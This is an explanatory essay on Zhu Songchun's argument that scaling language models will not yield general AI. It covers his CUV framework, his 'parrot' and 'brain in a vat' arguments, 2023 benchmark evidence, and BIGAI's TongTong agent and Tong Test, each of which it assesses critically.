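# Zhu Songchun's lectures on general AI and his case against scaling large models

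## Who is Zhu Songchun, and what does he mean by general AI?

Zhu Songchun (朱松纯, who publishes in English as Song-Chun Zhu) is a Chinese computer scientist known for his work in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with interpreting images. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and holds a chair at Peking University. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, he has argued in Chinese talks and interviews that language models like it will not become artificial general intelligence (AGI), however large they get. His alternative is TongTong (通通), an agent with built-in values that operates in a simulated world.

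A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In basic training, the network predicts the next word of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems. Zhu Yousong (2024) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (not Zhu Songchun) describes models with a few billion to several hundred billion parameters in *多模态大模型的实践与思考*. They learn from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a single training run can occupy thousands of chips for months.

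Scaling means improving models by adding parameters, data and computing power. Researchers have found that prediction error falls fairly regularly as these grow, and they call such regularities scaling laws. Zhu objects to the further claim that growth in these three quantities is sufficient for AGI. He told Xiaojing (2026), in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, an interview for Tencent Technology, that the industry reasons this way and that the logic is fundamentally flawed.

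### From image statistics to BIGAI

Zhu was born in 1968 in Ezhou, Hubei province. He studied at the University of Science and Technology of China, received his doctorate from Harvard in 1996 and joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002, according to the *South China Morning Post* (SCMP) article *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US*. In 2003 he and his co-authors won the Marr Prize, the highest honour in computer vision, for work on image parsing. Image parsing breaks an image down into its component patterns, much as a grammarian breaks down a sentence. Two decades later, the idea is central to his theory of general AI.

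He also contributed to the approach he now criticises. In 2005, at the Lotus Hill Institute in China, he built what BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* describes as the world's first large annotated image dataset, a set of labelled pictures from which a program can learn. The feature appeared in *Science* in March 2025 with the support of BIGAI and Peking University, so "first" is best read as the institute's own claim. According to the feature, Zhu came to think that large datasets and specific learning models were not enough for real intelligence. At UCLA he twice led research programmes that combined vision with cognitive science, and he began contrasting the parrot, which mimics words, with the crow, which pursues its own goals in the real world.

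In September 2020, after 28 years in the United States, he returned to China full time to found BIGAI. According to BIGAI's *迈向通用人工智能*, he is also dean of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and holds a chair at Tsinghua University. Since 2023 he has headed a state key laboratory that BIGAI and Peking University run together.

Zhu is building a rival to the large-model industry he criticises. BIGAI is a non-profit research institute backed by the Beijing city government and the national science and education ministries. According to its brochure, university professors and their students do the exploratory research, BIGAI assembles the results into complete systems, and joint laboratories with companies adapt them for use. The systems include an operating system for agents (TongOS), a programming language (TongPL), a simulator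 (TongSim) and TongTong. The brochure also presents a group of associated companies, one of which, DarkMatter AI (暗物智能), has raised more than a billion yuan.

### The main talks and texts

Zhu has repeated the core of his case for more than three years, with new comparisons along the way. These are the main occasions:

- Early 2024: he compared large models with climbing Everest and general AI with reaching the moon, a comparison that Xiaojing recalls.
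- 2024, a journal article: Zhu (2024), in *为人文赋理*, proposed to give machines a "heart" and to give the humanities a mathematical form.
- 11 January 2025, the Guanghua New Year Forum at Peking University: he called for independent Chinese thinking about AI. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reported the speech and an interview for the news outlet Economic View.
- 2025, the book *Giving Machines a Heart* (为机器立心): he described large models as brains in a vat, able to speak but without a real link from words to the world.
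- March 2026, a conversation with Tian Wei of the state broadcaster CGTN: he called AGI "a big mathematical space" and complained that companies use the term to raise money, as Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* records.
- 27 June 2026, a conference on innovation and entrepreneurship: Zhu (2026), in *朱松纯：科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩*, argued for building general agents with the human being as the standard.
- 19 July 2026, the Thinkers' Forum of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai: in an hour-long speech, which NetEase's *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026) carries in edited form, he described intelligence as active exploration that starts from inner values.
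- July 2026, the Tencent Technology interview, which he gave during the same conference: he restated his definition of AGI and defended his own route to it.

### Three conditions for general AI

Researchers have no agreed definition of AGI. Many definitions concern performance, such as doing most intellectual work as well as a person. Zhu's also concerns where a system's tasks and decisions come from. In January 2025 he gave Yuan three conditions. A general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, with no list fixed in advance. It must find tasks for itself in the situation before it, like a person who sees what needs doing (眼里有活儿, an everyday Chinese expression he used). And its own values must drive its decisions, whereas data drive the decisions of present systems.

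He gave Xiaojing the same three criteria in July 2026, in slightly more detail. "Unlimited" means that the agent can go beyond preset tasks and closed settings. Setting its own tasks includes planning and adjusting to feedback. Being value-driven means knowing why to do something and what one should or should not do. He added that an AGI needs physical common sense and an understanding of other people, and that its conduct must fit human values and social norms.

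This definition is demanding, and unusual even in Chinese. The translator of Yuan's article notes that Chinese writers who use the term 通用人工智能 usually mean broadly capable AI, without implying that it resembles human cognition, whereas Zhu means something like a person. According to ITHome's *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026), he told Chinese state television in July 2026 that general AI is in essence "making people" (造人), and concluded that the field needs humanities students.

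Zhu's claim that language models are not AGI is partly true by definition. A system that answered every scientific question better than any expert, but did nothing until someone asked, would fail his second and third conditions. It would not be AGI in his sense, whatever its effect on science or the job market. Zhu partly granted this point when he told Xiaojing that whether large models are useful in industry and whether they lead to AGI are two different matters. The testable part of his claim is his prediction that more scaling will not produce the missing abilities.

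### Small data, big tasks

Zhu's slogan for the alternative, "small data, big tasks", predates ChatGPT. He and eleven co-authors set it out at length in *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), where the first author is Yixin Zhu and Songchun Zhu is listed last. They were writing about computer vision, where researchers usually collected many labelled images and trained a classifier for one narrow job. They called this "big data for small tasks" and wanted the reverse, a single system with enough common sense to handle many tasks after little training.

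Their example is a person making coffee, who has to recognise the cup, grasp it, find the milk in the refrigerator and remember the sugar. Earlier research had found that a person can do all this within a minute, using one visual system for every step. An engineer following the standard practice of the time would have trained a separate model for each step.

Zhu and colleagues propose that an agent could learn each new task from few examples if it already had most of the knowledge the task required. They name five kinds of knowledge that carry over between tasks: what things are for, how they behave physically, what people intend, what causes what, and what people prefer. They call these the "dark matter" of vision because they explain a scene without appearing in the pixels. For example, a person who sees a tilted kettle expects water to come out, although the picture shows no water. Someone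 who sees a ketchup bottle standing on its cap understands that its owner wants gravity to pull the ketchup toward the opening.

"Big data for small tasks" was a fair description of image classifiers in 2020. It fits language models less well. They do need enormous amounts of data, so that half of the slogan still applies, but one model can translate, write code and answer questions about law. Zhu Yousong's slides list generality across a wide range of language tasks as a distinguishing feature of these models.

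### The CUV framework

Zhu describes every agent by three components, C, U and V, to specify what kind of agent would meet his conditions. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which lists Zhu as last author, gives the fullest statement of this framework.

V is a set of value functions covering the agent's urges, preferences and social feelings, and the interests of groups as well as its own. It resembles a long list of dimensions, such as health, wealth or peace, arranged in levels. The first level is the agent's own needs, the second is values that concern other individuals, such as reputation and responsibility, and the third is the values of a whole community.

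U is a set of "potential functions", or skills, written U = {u₁, u₂, …, u_N}. Each uᵢ takes in a scene x and produces its own type of output. One skill might name the objects in a picture and another might plan a movement. Learning can change each skill's parameters, and a skill counts as active once its accuracy passes a threshold.

C is the cognitive architecture, meaning the modules of the agent's mind and the connections between them, including its model of other minds. C determines which values matter now and which skills to use.

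He and colleagues take a hungry agent in a kitchen as their running example. A value selector in C first picks out the dimensions of V related to food. A skill selector then activates the skills that could help, such as recognising objects, reading a recipe and moving about. With these the agent builds a parse graph of the scene, a network whose nodes are things (stove, pot, ingredients) and whose links are relations (the pot is on the stove, the stove heats the pot). Next it generates a second parse graph, of a future kitchen in which it would be less hungry. The path from the first graph to the second is the task. The agent derives this task from the gap between the scene and its values, without being given an instruction. It then uses ordinary machine learning to find the actions that earn the most reward along the way.

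An agent's state at time t is the triple (Cₜ, Uₜ, Vₜ), a point in CUV space. The triple locates the agent as longitude, latitude and height locate a place, except that each coordinate is itself a large collection of functions. Two agents with identical skills but different values are different points. As an agent learns, its point moves, and its life so far is a trajectory. A "Tong Agent" has reached the human level in all three coordinates.

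How much of this is mathematics? The definitions are on paper, and so is a general equation for how an agent develops:

d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t)

In words, the rate at which the agent changes depends on its present state and the time. But everything of interest depends on the function Evo, which the paper does not specify. Zhu and his colleagues prove results only for three simple functions in its place.

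In the first stand-in, the agent's rate of change is a fixed symmetric matrix A multiplied by its present state. The agent settles down if all the eigenvalues of A (its rates of growth or decay) are negative. Zhu and his colleagues add that complex eigenvalues would produce cycles, but a real symmetric matrix has no complex eigenvalues. The second stand-in treats development as diffusion, like heat spreading through a network. They bound the error from computing this process in K steps, and the bound is proportional to 1/K. In the third, the agent moves downhill on an "energy" F, so dF/dt = −‖∇F‖² and F never rises, a conclusion they call obvious. Under further conditions, they show that an agent starting near a low point of F will converge, and that of two slightly different starts near a saddle point, at least one will escape it.

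These are standard kinds of result about differential equations, and they would still hold if the variables stood for temperatures. None of them explains how an agent acquires a new value, which is the part of the theory that matters most to Zhu. The paper describes the function that gives a situation's value as "unknown". Zhu and his colleagues define two kinds of completeness. Roughly, one is the ability to represent a scene in every reasonable human way, and the other is the ability to find and reach every situation that would serve the agent's values. They do not show that any system has either, and they report no experiments. Awkwardly, the suggested implementation also relies on big data, since the networks that build the parse graph would train on "large-scale labeled datasets".

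So the framework is for now a vocabulary with some mathematics attached. It may still be useful, since it requires a designer to say where an agent's goals come from, but it is not by itself an argument against language models. Zhu and his colleagues place supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in U and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in C, so a language model trained with these methods would have a place in the space too. Zhu says that such a model's V is thin or muddled, but no theorem in the paper shows that it must stay that way.

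### Giving machines a heart

V also connects Zhu's engineering to Chinese philosophy. He calls his programme "giving machines a heart" (为机器立心). The Chinese word *xin* (心) means both heart and mind, and the Confucian school of the mind is named after it. The school's best-known thinker, Wang Yangming (1472–1529), taught that people should look for moral principle in their own minds rather than in external things, and that everyone has an innate knowledge of right and wrong, *liangzhi* (良知).

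The first thing Zhu takes from this school is a view of perception. The *Science* feature quotes him summing up the school's teaching as "the reality we see comes from how our minds perceive". He concludes from this that AI needs something like the brain's top-down mechanisms, in which expectations and purposes shape what one sees. There is decent evidence for a modest version of this view. *Dark, Beyond Deep* describes an experiment in which people moved their eyes over the same picture differently depending on whether they had to classify it broadly, as a restaurant, or more narrowly, as a cafeteria.

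The other idea is that values come first. In his 2024 article, the machine's heart consists of a value system (V), which he identifies with Wang's *liangzhi*, and a cognitive architecture (C), which he identifies with the "heart" of Chan (Zen) Buddhism. In BIGAI's brochure, the heart is V alone, U is "principle" (理, *li*), and the heart should drive the principle. The usage is loose, but the main idea in both is that an agent should act because something matters to it.

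Zhu's borrowing from Wang fits machines poorly in one respect. Wang holds that every person already has *liangzhi* and that moral effort consists in acting on it, but a machine starts with nothing of the kind. Zhu and his colleagues speak of "predefining clear values and principles" for the agent, so somebody has to choose them. Wang's philosophy offers little help with that choice because in his account nobody has to make it.

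## Why does he say that larger language models will not become AGI?

Zhu tends to make three claims together: that today's language models lack something general intelligence needs, that scaling alone will never supply it, and that no system built around a language model can have it. Each claim needs different evidence. If a model fails a test, it lacks an ability today, but its successor may pass. Zhu needs an argument about how training works to show that scaling alone will never be enough, and a still stronger argument to rule out every system that contains a language model. He relies on five main arguments, some of which support more of these claims than others.

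### The parrot and the crow

Zhu contrasts a parrot that mimics words with a wild crow in a Japanese city that has a nut it cannot crack. The crow drops the nut on a road, where cars crush it, but the traffic makes the pieces dangerous to collect. So it moves to a wire above a pedestrian crossing, drops a nut there and waits for the lights to stop the cars. Nobody trained the crow, and it could not have practised thousands of times, because one bad mistake would have killed it. According to Tang Bohu (2026), in *现在说AI读懂人心为时尚早*, Zhu has kept the comparison as models have improved and still describes current ones as the "parrot paradigm".

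Zhu uses the two birds to argue that a language model lacks the understanding and purpose that the crow's trick requires. He reasons that training teaches the model which words are likely to follow which, and that a system can reproduce such regularities without understanding or wanting anything. In his WAIC speech he described a language model more technically, as essentially a tool for statistical pattern matching, without real understanding, reasoning or a grasp of causes.

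A system can imitate text without understanding it, but a very good predictor doesn't necessarily work that way. Text contains sums, proofs and detective stories, and a reliable way to predict the next line of a proof is to work out what follows. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The models could not have copied the proof, because nobody had found one before. One can still call this pattern matching, since mathematicians also recombine known techniques, but then the term no longer implies a limit on what the models can do.

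The crow also differs from a language model in purpose, because it always has some need to meet, while a chatbot does nothing between requests. Models do set intermediate goals when they work on a request. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which involves splitting up the work, running tests and changing the plan when something breaks. But somebody asked for the program, and a model that proves a conjecture need not have chosen it. The crow did not choose its hunger either, since evolution gave it that, and Zhu's own agents would get their basic values from their designers.

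### The brain in a vat

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, compared language models to the brain in a thought experiment that the philosopher Hilary Putnam described in 1981. The brain is kept in a vat and connected to a computer that gives it a convincing illusion of ordinary life. It could talk fluently about vats, but Putnam argued that its word "vat" does not refer to vats because it has never had any contact with a real one. Ma and colleagues reason that words get their meaning from a connection with things, and that a language model's words connect only to other words because it has only ever processed text. The model is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

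A language model differs from the brain in the tank because the people who wrote its training text had seen real tables and been hungry, whereas nothing the brain experiences can be traced back to real vats. Most of us have never detected a quark, but our word "quark" still refers to quarks because we learned it, indirectly, from physicists. A language model's words may refer to things in the same indirect way.

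The linguist Yuan Yulin argues in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么* (2025) that a model can learn quite a lot about the world from text. He rejects the comparison with the "Chinese room", John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. He thinks a language model is closer to a prisoner in Plato's cave, who sees only the shadows of things. He analyses sentences with the noun "table" and the adjective "hungry" to argue that text contains enough about how people deal with objects and sensations for a language model to build an approximate model of the world. He concludes that language models can still lead to AGI, even if language is only a tool for communication and not for thought.

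Ma and colleagues want more than an approximate model. They argue that to learn what a cup is, one should feel its weight and the heat of the tea, and have one's thirst quenched. Pictures and text together, they say, are "far from enough". This may be right for some purposes, such as picking up a full cup. But a missing sense usually makes a concept less complete without destroying it. People born blind, for example, can say many true things about colours.

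Researchers have meanwhile begun to connect these models to physical objects through robots. Zhang Hongjiang, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (a different institute from BIGAI), described two demonstrations at the China Development Forum in March 2024. In the first, a robot using a multimodal model, which processes images as well as text, was asked to pick out an extinct animal from a pile of toys and picked up the dinosaur. In the second, someone told the robot that they were thirsty, and it chose a bottle of water. Earlier robots could grasp a named object but could not handle an abstract description. The two demonstrations show that knowledge from text can guide what a robot picks up, but they don't show that a model can reliably control a body.

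In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma and colleagues propose raising agents in a realistic "meta-verse" of simulated objects, and TongTong operates in a world of this kind. This remedy has its own problem, because a mind whose whole world comes from a computer is exactly what Putnam described. If a model that has read about real cups cannot mean cups by "cup", an agent that has handled only simulated ones is hardly more able to.

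### What the 2023 paper found

*Brain in a Vat* mostly reviews other researchers' tests. Ma and colleagues concluded from them that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, generally scored well where memory and fluent language help and badly where a problem takes several steps of reasoning.

| Test | GPT-4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam | about 90th percentile | GPT-3.5: about 10th |
| AMC 10, a US school mathematics contest | 6th to 12th percentile | GPT-3.5: 10th to 19th |
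| Chinese college entrance exam, English | 93% | average person: 69% |
| Same exam, fill-in mathematics questions | 16% | average person: 73% |
| Hardest problems in the MATH collection | 29% | GPT-4 in a guided dialogue: 45% |
| *Only Connect* word-grouping puzzles | at most 7 solved | people: 285 of 494 |

The review also covers causal reasoning, abstract patterns, the understanding of other minds, and tasks such as multiplying long numbers. Accuracy at multiplication fell nearly to zero as the numbers got longer. On a test of inferring causes from correlations, GPT-4 had an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for random guessing.

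Ma and colleagues added two small tests of their own. In one, they gave two GPT-4 sessions the opening line "It is hot today" and let them chat. After one exchange about sunscreen and ice cream, the sessions began thanking each other, and they were still doing so five rounds later. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that dialogue without grounding becomes repetitive. The evidence is weak because the test used only one opening line and had no human pairs for comparison. Developers also train chatbots to be polite and helpful, which could explain why two sessions with no task kept thanking each other.

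The other test was Problem 2 of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, because Microsoft researchers had reported that GPT-4 could solve a simplified version. The original asks for every function f from positive numbers to positive numbers such that, for each x, exactly one y satisfies

x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2.

GPT-4 gave the right answer, f(x) = 1/x, with a wrong proof. It assumed without justification that f is continuous, and asserted without proof that the one y for each x must be x itself. That assertion is true and has a short proof. If some x had a different partner y, then x would not be its own partner, so f(x) > 1/x, and likewise f(y) > 1/y. The left-hand side would then be greater than x/y + y/x, which is at least 2, a contradiction.

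In 2023, a leading model could not find a five-line olympiad argument. Its successors prove research conjectures, so the mathematical part of the review is now mainly of historical interest, but the part about acting remains more relevant. Ma and colleagues say the missing piece of AGI is Wang Yangming's "unity of knowing and acting", and they illustrate it with an experiment on children. A machine lights up and makes a sound when someone puts a "blicket" on it, and the child has to find out which objects are blickets. Children who tried combinations themselves did better than those who only watched, especially on questions about what would happen if an object were added or removed. In a computer version of the task, which Zhu helped to design, existing learning methods did worse than a simple search, and language models did no better than random choice.

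Models now learn by trial and error in much this way when they write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. But what a model learns usually stays in its notes for that task and does not change its parameters, whereas a child who has found the blicket keeps the knowledge.

### Species and architecture

Zhu's most ambitious argument is about cognitive architecture. He told Xiaojing that different animals have different architectures, and that no amount of data and training gives an animal abilities beyond the limits of its own. In his view, large models lack a stable model of the world, causal mechanisms, goals and a structure of values, so adding parameters, data and computing power will not turn them into AGI.

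Every architecture has limits, but biologists learned what cats cannot learn by watching cats rather than from a diagram of the brain. To show that language models have a particular ceiling, Zhu would need either a proof or a series of models that stop improving at it. His comparison also treats training as an animal's education. Training a network from random parameters does part of what evolution did for the animal, since it forms the system that later learns from examples in a prompt. Zhu has granted that this objection has some merit.

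The 2023 results show how easy it is to mistake the effect of how a model is used for a limit of its architecture. *Brain in a Vat* reproduces scores for the same models with and without "chain of thought", a method in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With this method, GPT-4 rose from 51% to 74% on algebra word problems and from 72% to 90% on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test, with no change to its parameters. Ma and colleagues were right that quick, intuitive answers were not enough for reasoning, but a language model could also give slower, step-by-step answers.

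### The pupil with the exam papers

Zhu told Xiaojing that someone who gets hold of a pile of exam papers in advance, without building up knowledge or learning to think, does not become generally able. He used this comparison to explain why neither more data nor high scores impress him. A score is evidence of ability only if the pupil has not seen the questions, and developers train models on much of the internet, which contains many test questions. Ma and colleagues make the same complaint and add that outsiders cannot check whether a model has seen the questions, because companies do not publish their training data.

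They also cite an experiment in which Zhu and other researchers replaced the words in logic puzzles about bears and cows with meaningless labels such as "e4", keeping the logic the same. *Brain in a Vat* reports that performance fell close to chance. That is fair for ChatGPT, which scored 56% when guessing would score 50%, but GPT-4 fell from 86% to 71%, a clear loss that still left it well above chance. People also reason better about familiar things than about letters.

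The paper also warns about misreading sudden jumps in ability. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability x, so its chance of completing the task is x¹⁰. As x rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, success on the task goes from 0.1% to 35% to 90%. A reader who sees only the final scores may think that an ability has suddenly emerged, although the model was improving steadily. This is a good reason to distrust claims of emergence, and an equally good reason to doubt that a score of zero proves a model is making no progress.

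The pupil comparison does not fit open problems, because no paper with the solution exists to collect. Zhu can still argue, more narrowly, that success on well-defined questions may not carry over to messier work. He grants that models are useful for chat, writing and help with code, but does not consider them general. He told Xiaojing that moving from a demonstration to real production raises problems of accuracy, long-term planning, checking results, cost and responsibility. There is some support for this outside mathematics. Tang cites Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* for the finding that models still failed about a third of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, though stronger models have appeared since.

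### Social intelligence

At WAIC in July 2026, Zhu made social intelligence central to his case. Xiaojing paraphrases it as understanding responsibilities, rights and interests, guessing intentions, reading between the lines and taking part in complex cooperation. Zhu considers it the last barrier to AGI and thinks every current model fails at it completely. The technology outlet 机器之心, in *大模型、机器人之外，社会智能补上AGI第三极* (2026), likewise presents it as a third field beside language models and robots. But it rates language models more highly than Zhu does, crediting them with logical reasoning.

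The word "blank" was already too strong in 2023. Ma and colleagues reproduce a story of the kind psychologists use to test children's theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room, and then Michal moves the ring to box B. Asked where Natalie will look for it, ChatGPT correctly answered box A. In a second version, Natalie stays in the room and can see the ring being moved, but ChatGPT still answered box A. It had apparently learned the usual form of the story without keeping track of what Natalie saw. The researchers whose work the paper reviews disagreed about whether such models had a fragile theory of mind or only appeared to have one.

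Neither these results nor theorems reveal much about the models of 2026. A fair test would need to use unfamiliar situations, include controls like the second ring story, and run long enough for the people involved to mislead the model, change their minds and hold it to promises. Until models are tested this way, Zhu's doubt is reasonable, but his "blank paper" claim is unproven.

Zhu's favourite example would not settle the question. Tang reports that Zhu pointed to choosing a spouse, which involves looks, memory, guilt and family. Tang adds that a model can score candidates on a hundred criteria but cannot capture how your heart softens when you see the other person bend down to tie a shoelace. Maybe it can't, but a human matchmaker can't feel that for a client either. The example is about having a feeling, while Zhu defines social intelligence as understanding other people's feelings.

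### Scaling alone, and systems built around a model

Since 2023, the evidence has gone against many of Zhu's claims about what models lack, at least on reasoning. His claim about scaling has held up better. In the WAIC speech, he recalled predictions that AGI would need a million graphics chips, and later ten million, and said that more and more people now admit that size alone will not produce it. Besides making models larger, developers have trained them by reward on problems with checkable answers, given them more time to reason and connected them to tools, so scale alone cannot explain the 2026 proofs.

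The direct evidence that scaling fails is weaker. Ma and colleagues cite 11 datasets on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, for instance because they repeated a memorised sequence when told to change it. This shows that size can hurt on particular tasks, but it may still help on most others.

It is also unclear how many of Zhu's opponents disagree with him here. In January 2025 he complained to Yuan that people who equate general AI with big data, computing power and large models neglect better algorithms and better data, but the large laboratories work on both. Xiaojing says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic expect further gains from changes in architecture, stronger reasoning and combining text with other media.

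Zhu has offered the least support for his claim that no system built around a language model could be AGI. Engineers can give a model a standing aim, a memory and a real or simulated body. Voyager, a 2023 system, did part of this in the game Minecraft. It used GPT-4 to propose its next task and write code to carry it out, and it stored the code that worked for later use. Ma and colleagues, who mention Voyager, object that such systems draw heavily on what the internet already contains about a subject. This is a fair criticism of Voyager, since players have written a great deal about Minecraft. Ma and colleagues might add that people gave Voyager its overall aim, to explore, but people would also give Zhu's agent its built-in values. Zhu also hasn't explained why a language model could not supply many of the skills (U) in his framework, with an architecture (C) and values (V) built around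 it.

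## What is TongTong, and would built-in values make such an agent safe?

TongTong is a computer program that controls an animated girl in a three-dimensional simulated world. BIGAI demonstrated it at a forum in April 2024 and calls it the world's first general agent. It is BIGAI's attempt to build the kind of agent the CUV framework describes.

### From a tabletop to a town

Zhu described TongTong's development in his March 2026 conversation with CGTN, which Geopolitechs transcribed. At first, its world was a tabletop with toys, where it picked up objects and piled them into shapes. The team then gave it a room to walk, dance and turn somersaults in, and later a three-bedroom flat with a washing machine, where it had parents, grandparents and a younger brother called Tian Tian. About eighteen months before the interview, TongTong started at a simulated kindergarten. It now operates in a town,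 where one of its tasks was apparently to find out who was responsible for a cat that had scratched a woman. It had to go back and forth between several people to do this.

Much of what Zhu describes as a child growing up is engineers enlarging a simulation. If "small data, big tasks" is right, an agent will need little new training when it moves from the tabletop to the flat, but Zhu gives no figures in this account for how much TongTong needed.

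*TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes BIGAI's simulator. It runs on Unreal Engine, software for making video games, and offers 115 indoor scenes and a continuous town with schools, homes, shops, hospitals and traffic. A program makes more interiors by cutting existing ones into rooms, joining the rooms at their door frames and moving or replacing objects. Designers then discard the implausible results. Fixed rules and language models together control the background characters, so the simulator BIGAI offers for training its alternative to language models already uses them.

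BIGAI presented TongTong 3.0 in March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. Xiaojing mentions improvements in spatial, cognitive and social intelligence. BIGAI also presented the "Tong Brain" (通脑) there, which is meant to connect such an agent to physical robots. According to BIGAI's brochure, one part uses spatial perception and memory to interpret a scene and decide what to do, and another controls the robot's movements. The brochure gives no success rates for either part.

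### How a crying baby becomes a task

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper in the journal *Engineering* with Zhu as its last author, explains self-chosen tasks with household examples. In one, an agent comes across a baby crying on the floor. One cycle of such an agent might go as follows.

The agent first perceives the scene and represents it as a parse graph, which shows that the baby is on the floor and crying, toy blocks lie around it, and a ball is under the sofa. It then compares the scene with its values. Suppose it has three, weighted 0.5 for care, 0.3 for fun and 0.2 for tidiness. For each possible task, it estimates how much the task would improve or worsen things on each value, from −10 to 10. The numbers are invented for illustration.

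| Possible task | Care (0.5) | Fun (0.3) | Tidiness (0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort the baby | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Tidy up the blocks | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Play with the blocks | 0 | 9 | −2 | 2.3 |

Comforting the baby scores highest, so it becomes the task. Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair of sets:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

Here φ_initial contains every state of the room in which the baby is crying, and φ_target contains every state in which the baby is calm. Both are sets because nobody can restore a room to exactly one state, and the position of each block doesn't matter for this task.

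To plan, the agent needs to know about causes. If the baby is crying because its ball rolled under the sofa, the agent can walk over, reach underneath and hand the ball back. After acting, the agent looks again. If the baby is still crying, the baby may be hungry, and the agent needs another plan. Once the baby is calm, comforting it gains almost nothing, so tidying up becomes the most valuable task.

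The agent's choice depends heavily on the weights. If the designers swap the weights on care and fun, playing scores higher, 4.1 to 3.2, and the baby keeps crying.

Peng and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting preferences that need not change with the task, such as tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition. In reinforcement learning, "value" instead means the reward an agent can expect from a given state when it follows a given strategy.

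### The Tong Test

Peng and colleagues propose the Tong Test because they think no fixed list of tasks can establish general intelligence. They argue that if N tasks are not enough, N + 1 are not enough either, but the same reasoning would show that adding grains of sand one at a time never produces a heap. Their own test is also finite in practice, since they accept that an examiner can use only a finite sample of the endless new scenes the platform is supposed to generate.

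The test has five scales for ability (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, movement, and learning) and a sixth for values. Each scale has five levels. The ability levels are based on milestones in infant development, the judgement of AI experts and the way AI has developed so far. The value levels start with survival needs, go on to emotional and social values, and end with the values of a group. An agent's level on each scale is the level of the hardest task it can complete, so its result is six numbers. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in movement, level 3 in cognition and level 2 in values.

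The examiner tests the agent's values by giving it no instructions. In one sample task, a cup stands near the edge of a table, and moving it to a safer place counts as evidence that the agent values safety. The paper's other examples are a hundred-dollar bill on the floor, which the agent should not treat as rubbish, and a small child who asks for sharp scissors.

Testing values as well as abilities is a good idea, since an agent that chooses its own tasks could be very capable and still choose badly. But an examiner can't tell from this one scene why the agent moved the cup. An agent that cares only about tidiness might do the same, and so might a robot with a single rule about cups. More scenes could separate these cases, such as a cup that is untidy but safe, or a neat row of cups about to fall. Peng and colleagues require new scenes for every test so that agents cannot memorise them.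 But they also say that the test scenarios can be used for training, so Zhu's complaint about language models and exam papers could also apply to their test.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, thinks such tests are worth playing with but can't measure general intelligence definitively, because it has no precise definition, unlike temperature. He gives this view in Mindplex's *This test is useful, but it's not meaningful to have a single litmus test*.

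### Does TongTong match a child of five or six?

BIGAI's estimate of TongTong's level has risen. The abstract of Zhu's 2025 talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, puts TongTong at the level of a three- or four-year-old child on the Tong Test (ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*). By July 2026 the estimate was five to six years old. BIGAI's brochure attributes this estimate to "many comparative tests" and applies it to TongTong's intelligence as a whole. Xiaojing writes more cautiously that, by the team's own evaluation, some of TongTong's cognitive and behavioural abilities have reached that level.

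BIGAI built the agent, the simulator and the test, and also did the measuring. The brochure does not give the number of children who took part, their tasks or their scores, and *The Tong Test* proposes a method but reports no results for TongTong. It is also unclear how six separate levels are combined into one age. A five-year-old who can follow a story may be unable to tie a shoelace, and an agent's abilities could be far more uneven.

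The *Science* feature that BIGAI and Peking University supported contains no experiment, so it doesn't fill this gap. It is a good source for Zhu's views but does not independently confirm that TongTong works.

No outside group is known to have replicated TongTong's results, the agent's code is not public, and no published test compares it directly with a language model. Sun and colleagues have released the simulator's code, so other researchers can test their own agents but not TongTong. The brochure nevertheless says that TongTong learns more efficiently than large models, acts more independently and is easier to explain.

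BIGAI could run the missing comparison between TongTong and a language model. Peng and colleagues describe an adapter that supplies whatever ability a tested model lacks, so a language model could be given simulated eyes and hands and tested with the same crying baby. The designers would also need to give the language model TongTong's list of values. Otherwise, the test would only confirm that an agent with a standing aim does more unprompted than one without. If TongTong then did better with less training, that would be real evidence for Zhu's approach.

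### The safety proposal

To keep such agents safe, Zhu proposes that designers give them explicit values and an architecture that people can read, so that people can see why an agent chose a task. He also says agents should understand other minds, and people should widen the agents' freedom only gradually.

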